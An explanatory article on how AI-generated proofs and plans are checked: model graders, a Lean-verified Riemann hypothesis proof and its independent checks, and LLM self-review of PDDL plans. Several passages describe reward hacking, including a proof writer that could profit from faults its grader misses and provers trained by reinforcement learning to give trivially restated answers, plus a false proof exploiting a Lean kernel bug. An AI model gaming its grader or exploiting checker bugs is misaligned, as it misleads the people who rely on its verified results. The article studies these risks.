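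Examiners have since moved to research-level problems, which are harder to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI proofs. Like many journals, they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

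In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and then people reviewed every one by hand. Small wording problems in the marking schemes often misled the models and caused much of their disagreement with the reviewers.

### Proofs with planted faults

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 model graders on proofs with known faults. They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target mark for each, and planted faults that would lower the score to that target under the marking scheme. Most of the faults were logical gaps or misused theorems. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting solutions.

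The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. It equals 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Graders compared | Kappa | Marks within one point |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.76 | 85% |
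| Experts and the best model, given a correct solution and the marking scheme | 0.69 | 69% |
| Experts and the best model, given neither | 0.53 | 54% |

The model figures are based on the average of 16 attempts at marking each solution. With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.76 and 0.69 could be partly luck. But most models did much worse than the best one. Even with the correct solution and the marking scheme, GPT-5 reached 0.59 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.49. GPT-4o reached 0.06 and gave about three points too many on average.

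Some small models did better without the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme led these models to award most of the points on each line. Planted faults may make the task easier than marking real model proofs, since code reviewers caught planted bugs more often than bugs that models had made.

To improve the marking, Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader, which makes a model argue for every possible mark before settling on one. The model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair each mark is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. After one rating for every mark, the software repeatedly asks for another rating of whichever mark has the highest value of

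average rating + *c* √(2 ln *t* / *N*).

Here *t* is the current round number, *N* is the number of ratings the mark has received, and *c* is 0.25. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so one unlucky rating doesn't rule out a mark. In round 10, a mark with two ratings averaging 0.75 has a value of 1.13, while a mark with a single rating of 0.5 has a value of 1.04, so the first mark gets the next rating.

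| Model grader | Kappa with a majority vote of 16 attempts | Kappa with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The majority votes used the instructions from ProofGrader, an earlier grading method. MABGrader improved three of the four models but not the best one, and none of the four reached the experts' level of agreement. Gemini's average over-marking fell from 1.3 points to 0.3. The method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new theorem.

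### Errors that cost no marks

A grader can find a mistake and still give the wrong mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 exam answers by high school students. The most accurate, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by at least two points on 26% of the answers, and the least accurate, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of the marks differed from the first person's by two points or more.

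One question, worth 14 points, asked students to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it. A student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, which is twice the correct value, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The expert gave this answer 2 points. Gemini 3 Pro found the mistake and labelled it a "Major Error", but gave the answer 11 points because the later steps followed reasonably from the mistake. By coincidence, the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one over the given interval, so a correct minimum didn't show that the work was correct.

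Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence, then treated the whole sequence as geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both errors but gave the proof 10 points, while the expert gave it 5.

Some exams give credit for correct work that follows a mistake, as Gemini did, but this marking scheme did not call for such leniency. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's score was wrong by two points or more. In 26 of them, the main dispute was over how many points to deduct for a mistake. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised the share of scoring errors this large from 29% to 35%.

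The reward in training is usually the score alone, so if a grader describes an error but takes off few points, training does little to discourage the error.

The judges also graded model-written answers more accurately than students' answers to the same questions. Gemini was off by at least two points on 13% of the model-written answers and 29% of the students'. A grader tested only on model-written work may therefore be less reliable on human work than it was in testing.

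### Judges that fill in the missing step

A judge may miss a gap in an argument because it supplies the missing step itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, studied puzzles built from explicit facts and rules, which allow a program to check every step. In one puzzle, a model had to prove a statement that can be shortened to "Controlled". It had already derived "Operational", and the puzzle also supplied:

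- Fact 2: Dispensers.
- Rule 5: If Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled.

In its next step, the model cited "Operational" and Fact 2 to conclude "Controlled", but left out Rule 5. The step is invalid as written because both cited statements could be true while "Controlled" was false. Prover9, a program that checks logical deductions, rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in Rule 5 themselves.

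This omission matters even though the puzzle stated the rule and the conclusion was true, because in a new proof the missing rule may be the very thing that needs proving, or it may be false. The same habit appeared in one of the student exams, where a student wrote that three sides of a triangle were equal "by the Law of Cosines" without showing the algebra. Gemini gave full marks, 14 points, on the grounds that this "implies this step was performed", while the expert gave 9.

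Judges can also reject a valid step because it combines several inferences. In another solution, a model used "A or B", "if A, then not C" and "if B, then not C" to conclude "not C". The step is valid because "not C" follows whichever of A and B is true, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, marked it invalid.

The same model did much better when Wu and colleagues had it translate each step into formal logic and used Prover9 to check whether the step was valid. Agreement with human annotators on whole proofs rose from 71% to 95%, even though the model had a reference solution only when it judged proofs without Prover9. These puzzles were generated from formal logic, so they are unusually easy to translate. Translating an olympiad proof into a formal language such as Lean takes far more work.

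### Training a proof writer against a proof grader

Despite these weaknesses, a model grader can provide a useful training reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the company DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and then used it to train another to write them.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a proof with minor faults, or 0 for a proof with a fatal fault. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs on the same scale. During training, the grader earned more reward the closer its score was to the experts'.

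Under this reward, if an expert had given a proof 0, the grader could earn full reward by also giving it 0, even if the faults it listed did not exist. A proof writer that relied on those criticisms would waste effort trying to fix them. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so inventing faults reduced the reward.

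The average rating of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the second grader, and the first had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the increase is weaker evidence than a fresh check by experts would be.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

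0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism.

The trained grader supplied the proof score. If the self-criticism is otherwise rated as perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula encourages the writer to be honest only about faults the grader finds. When the grader finds a fault, the writer earns a higher reward for admitting it than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing it. But if the grader misses a fatal fault and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that claims the proof is correct earns the full reward.

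Something similar could happen when the grader helps label its own training data. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with many separate analyses of each proof, and used the second grader's approach to confirm any faults those analyses reported. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof was labeled 1. Running more analyses makes it more likely that one will catch a fault, but a proof whose faults they all miss enters the training data labeled as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in spot checks.

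The finished system wrote correct proofs, not just ones that convinced the model grader used in training and selection. For the hardest contests, it generated many candidate proofs, criticized and revised them for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. They judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

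Other results are less independent because they rely on scores from DeepSeek's own grader. By those scores, DeepSeek's system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems, and its proofs improved with revision. Only DeepSeek's system had been trained to score well with that grader, so the comparison may exaggerate its lead.

The expert marks also don't show whether the writer learned to exploit the grader on some problems. They cover the finished system's best proofs, but exploitation would show up during training as a growing share of faulty proofs among those the grader accepted. To measure that, experts would have to mark accepted proofs from several stages of training, including proofs for problems the system could not really solve.

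## The Riemann hypothesis proof and what a formal check settles

DeepSeek needed experts to confirm its proofs because its model grader could miss a gap. If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step instead. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge published no written version because, he said, attempts at one exceeded 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct.

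### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean keeps a statement separate from its proof:

```lean
def Claim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5

theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The first line names a false statement. Lean accepts it because naming a statement doesn't assert that it is true. The second line states that 2 + 2 = 4. The proof, after the `:=` sign, is `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and confirm that they match. If the 4 were a 5, Lean would reject the line.

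A person, a search program or a language model can supply the many steps of a longer proof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks the finished proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". A poor search may fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a wrong one unless the kernel has a bug.

Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` treats related objects as equal once they have been grouped together, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. An author can add more axioms, including the theorem that needs proving. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and counts as an added axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends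 on.

### Four questions about 17 million lines

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post gives four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

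**Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained a statement that amounts to this:

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
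  z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at *z*, and *z* is neither one of the known zeros nor 1, then the real part of *z* is 1/2. Excluding 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there. The statement mentions 1 because Lean requires every function to return something for every input.

Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this short statement, but other statements are much harder to vet. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

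Code that fails to compile proves nothing, and a very large proof is difficult even to try compiling. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical exported files.

Lean lets authors redefine basic notation, even the natural numbers. A file can therefore appear to prove a famous theorem while proving something else, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. To rule this out, the community put Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs then confirmed that his theorem matched it.

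Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks on the day of the announcement and logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks covered five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

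| Check | Result | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the source | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors | A missing file or a broken step |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | A gap filled with `sorry`, or an extra assumption |
| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | All 8,322 files were identical | A changed definition, such as that of the zeta function |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | No rejections | A result that bypassed the kernel during compilation |
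| Compare the theorems with separate statements | All five matched | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis |
| Run other kernels | nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean accepted the proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel |

Five modules hit a time limit in lean4lean and passed after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so their failure didn't indicate an error in the proof. Two other checks were still running that evening, and the communities reported the next day that both tools had accepted the proof.

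Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

### When the checker has a bug

The last row of the table matters because Lean's kernel had recently accepted a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. It contained no `sorry` but exploited a kernel bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account as quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

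The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this. Agreement between checkers is therefore strong evidence that a proof is correct, but not a guarantee.

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, built con-leche to deal with this problem and describes it in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner had not seen any AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but agents had become good at finding such bugs.

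Some faults lie outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits presented a tiny false proof that passed in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used for the Riemann proof. The logical definition of one text-handling function returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction.

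The trick needs a command called `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code and adds an axiom. That axiom would appear in the proof's axiom list, and the list for the Riemann proof doesn't include it. Provers do use this command. *h1* (2026) describes removing 35 accepted proofs by another system over nine runs because they used it. Those proofs may well have been correct, but they relied on compiled code as well as the kernel.

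### Proving the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and makes one slip:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 2) (h₂ : n % 2 = 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder when *n* is divided by 2. It should be 0 for an even number, but the theorem requires it to be 2. No number leaves a remainder of 2, so the theorem applies to no numbers. The last two lines prove it from the contradiction between its conditions, with no mention of primes. Such a statement is vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing meets its conditions. Trying it on 4 would reveal the mistake, because 4 should meet the conditions and doesn't.

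Other slips make a statement false, so even a good prover can't prove it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A misstatement can therefore cause either a false accept or a false reject.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, found a way to detect some of the false accepts. They had models translate 626 school and contest problems, each with exactly one answer, into Lean with a slot for the answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same problem, the translation must be wrong.

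One problem is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted a proof for 6 as well as for the correct answer, 3.

Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements produced by three openly available translation models, and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%. At least 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were therefore unfaithful to the original problem. The unfaithful share was larger for harder contests. The test flagged 1.8% of all statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

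These figures are minimums, because a wrong translation may still have only one provable answer, or the prover may miss a second answer. LLM judges were a less reliable check. Two judges both called 17 of the 225 flagged statements faithful, and changed their verdicts only when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

### An Erdős problem with a missing condition

The mistake can also be in the original problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, found a Lean proof for Problem 124 in a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection's website, wrote in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that the AI had solved the easier one. The proof was correct, and Erdős had posed that version in print.

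But the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key condition. Without that condition, the problem followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem within hours.

Problem 728 had a better outcome. Its wording was vague, and the first AI solution settled only one reading of it. After people on the website's forum agreed on the intended reading, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved the problem under that reading too, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

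Problem 124 came from a public collection of Lean statements described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection now contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. They regularly run provers on the whole collection, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means the statement is wrong. They also attach small test statements, such as simple cases with known answers, to check that a definition behaves as it should.

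Errors of this kind don't undermine most AI results. *OEIS Open* (2026) cites an earlier project in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no misstatements. Those conjectures were about number sequences, and such conjectures usually have short statements.

Using a statement that somebody else wrote in advance removes the prover's temptation to adjust it. The Riemann proof used Mathlib's statement, and OpenAI used one from *Formal Conjectures* for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down.

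### A valid Lean proof and a wrong paper

Many AI-generated papers come with Lean code that doesn't verify their main theorem, though a reader may assume it does. Of 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem, according to Buzzard. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

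Even when the code proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. Asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

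Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They claim only that Lean hasn't checked the paper's version, not that it is false. The mismatch doesn't affect the final theorem, because the Lean proof uses a different argument to reach it.

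In another case, the written argument did contain an error. While preparing *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the researchers found a gap in ChatGPT's draft after Aristotle had already completed the formal proof. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language to find out how Aristotle had completed the proof despite the gap. It had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked, and they put the new version in the paper.

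Translating a paper into a formal proof can also reveal mistakes in the paper. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that several AI reviews had passed. When GPT-5.6 Sol began to formalize that paper, the work revealed gaps within two days, and the model repaired them. So a formal proof is useful evidence about a paper if somebody compares the two.

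The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no paper, but that also leaves readers without an explanation. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. The guide reduces the result to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove them, so the explanation is still incomplete, although the theorem is certain.

A valid proof may also be little use to others, much as a working patch may be hard to maintain. Mathlib's reviewers often send back proofs that the kernel accepts. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) gives an example in which a contributor re-proved a result already in the library, and the final version replaced the proof with a single line.

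### Correct proofs marked wrong

Formal checks can also reject good work, usually because the translation into formal language or the search for a proof fails. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks university students' written proofs. It translates each step into Lean, has a language model try to prove the step, and turns the result into feedback in plain English.

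The researchers tested LeanSide on 137 proofs by 23 students from a linear algebra course. Experts judged 56 of the proofs fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to accept about a quarter of the correct proofs.

The errors had two main causes. LeanSide used a fast model and a library of helper results built around the expected solutions, so the model sometimes couldn't prove a valid step in an unusual approach. Students also left out details that a human reader would fill in. A student might write *P* = *U*Σ*V* without saying that the symbols are matrices, and the system might treat them as ordinary numbers.

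The formal check wrongly rejected only 4% of correct, faithfully translated steps. But a typical submission had about eight steps, and one wrong rejection was enough to fail the whole proof. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a step is false, while a completed proof establishes the statement that Lean received.

That statement may differ from what the student wrote. LeanSide mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps, often by correcting them. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the multiplication was impossible and the Lean code wouldn't compile, so the translating model fixed the student's error. To help students notice such changes, the system shows each Lean step in plain language beside the original. Students recognized 83% of the unfaithful translations that the experts had identified.

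Guo and colleagues found one case where the system accepted a wrong step. The system had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact, so it never sent the step to Lean for proof.

### Programs with proofs

Lean is also a programming language, so a developer can write a program in it and prove that the program meets a specification. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives an example in *Lean* (2026). A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result returns the original, at every compression level and for every input smaller than 1,024³ bytes.

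Yet this property alone would be a weak specification, like the one for sorting that an empty list satisfied. A much simpler pair of functions also meets it:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged. The theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof, but the output is no smaller than the input. A specification for zlib should also require the output to follow the standard format, so that other programs can read it. An ordinary test that tries to open a compressed file with existing software would catch this problem immediately.

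The risk grows when a model writes the specification as well as the program and its proof, because an easier specification makes both the program and the proof easier to write. Lin and colleagues describe this happening with mathematics problems. A prover asked to find all *x* for which *x*² = 4 can answer "the set of all *x* for which *x*² = 4". Lean accepts this, and reinforcement learning that rewards accepted proofs teaches provers to do it. Lin and colleagues' system prevents this by letting the prover suggest new answers only as whole numbers or decimals.

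Asking the model to review its own specification is a weak safeguard. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI self-review during a large Lean project. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever bigger changes to the code, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before an agent tries to prove it, and again whenever the agent stays stuck.

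## Plans reviewed by a model and plans run through a validator

A computer can check a plan much as Lean checks a proof, if someone has written down what each action requires and what it changes. Planning researchers write this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

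The classic example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. This is the action for picking up a block from the table:

```pddl
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?block) (clear ?block))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?block))
               (not (clear ?block)) (holding ?block)))
```

The block must have nothing on top of it and must be on the table, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and the three preconditions are no longer true. In general, if *s* is the set of facts that are true now, an action *a* leads to the state

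*s*′ = (*s* minus the facts that *a* makes false) plus the facts that *a* makes true.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal.

### A plan that fails at its third step

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here is a plan:

1. Pick up B.
2. Put B on C.
3. Pick up A.
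4. Put A on B.

This reads sensibly. It builds the tower from the bottom up, and steps 2 and 4 create exactly the two relations in the goal. VAL, the standard program for validating PDDL plans, works through the states instead:

| Step | Preconditions | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B clear, B on the table, hand empty | Yes | C on A; hand holding B |
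| Put B on C | Hand holding B, C clear | Yes | B on C, C on A; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A clear, A on the table, hand empty | No, because C is on A | |

VAL reports the first step that fails and the unmet precondition. The same four steps work if the plan begins by taking C off A and putting it on the table.

### GPT-4 as its own reviewer

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could check plans as VAL does. Besides Blocksworld, they used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames everything so that familiar words don't help. They also used two puzzles that a program can easily check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.

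GPT-4 proposed a solution and then reviewed it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again after seeing the criticism, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, the reviewer was a program that always judges correctly. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each condition.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 reviews | Program reports only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
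|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 misjudged individual solutions:

| Task | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
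| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 had low false-accept rates for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld only because it rejected nearly everything. It rejected correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones, so self-review gave worse results than keeping the first answer.

In Blocksworld, false accepts are the main danger because the loop continues until GPT-4 accepts a plan. If every attempt were faulty and each had an independent 18.6% chance of acceptance, GPT-4 would accept one within 15 rounds about 95% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. GPT-4 had judged the plan valid in 38 of the 45 Blocksworld runs that ended with an invalid plan.

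Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a reliable checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where fresh attempts did as well as detailed feedback, but not those for ordinary Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%.

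### The model proposes and the validator decides

The same research group turned this into a general design called LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics tests it. Any faults go back to the model, and the system releases a plan only when all the critics accept it.

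If the critics never accept a faulty plan, every released plan is valid no matter how often the model makes mistakes. The model's quality determines only whether the loop finds a plan. Running out of attempts doesn't show that no plan exists, and models are poor at recognizing when none does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older models on tasks that included impossible ones, and the models recognized these in only 32 of 360 attempts.

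### How well current models plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves. Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of PDDL problems translated into ordinary language. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld problems in that set. Newer models have made that argument outdated.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) uses 360 new problems from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with half an hour per problem on a single processor core. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231.

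Gemini gave no valid plan for the remaining 115 problems. A conventional planner is built to return only valid plans, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

Models did much worse in another study. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025, updated in 2026) tested GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller models with PlanBench's prompts. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action. This average includes the smaller models and excludes about a third of all attempts, which produced no usable plan.

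The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On problems about directing satellites, 3% of plans were valid when the prompt used ordinary language without an example, and 57% were valid when it used PDDL with an example. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

A plan can also fail without breaking a rule. On the satellite problems, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans could run from start to finish, but only 39% reached the goal.

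### Self-review that imitates the validator

Self-review has improved too, mainly when the model follows the procedure used by the validator VAL. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to take each action in turn, look up and check its preconditions, and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote of five reviews raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached when VAL reviewed its plans.

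On problems with three to seven blocks, self-review with these instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues gave the model only the problem and the plan and asked for a general step-by-step assessment, accuracy was 57.5%. Part of GPT-4's earlier failure may therefore have come from how it reviewed plans, although the two studies also used different models and prompts.

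False accepts remained the most common error, and they mattered more on larger problems. On a separate test set with up to seven blocks, self-review reached 79.5% and the validator VAL reached 92.7%.

A reviewer helps less when it relies on the planner's understanding of the situation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second copy of the model approve each action before an agent took it. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't look at the current state. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without it.

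Model reviews can also be inconsistent, whereas VAL always returns the same result for the same plan. When GPT-5-mini judged the same set of plans three times in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the measured success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points.

### When nobody has written the rules

The main objection to validators is that they are only as good as their model of the world, and most real plans have no such model. For example, no standard file lists the preconditions for organizing a conference. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that somebody has to write the validator, and suggest that language models draft the rules for experts to correct.

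La Malfa and colleagues tried this without the experts. Their system has a language model translate a problem into PDDL, which a conventional planner then solves. On three PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% when it planned directly and 100% with the translation. But those problems were originally written in PDDL, so there was a clean set of rules to recover. On everyday problems about calendars, meetings and trips, the translation did not clearly improve the results.

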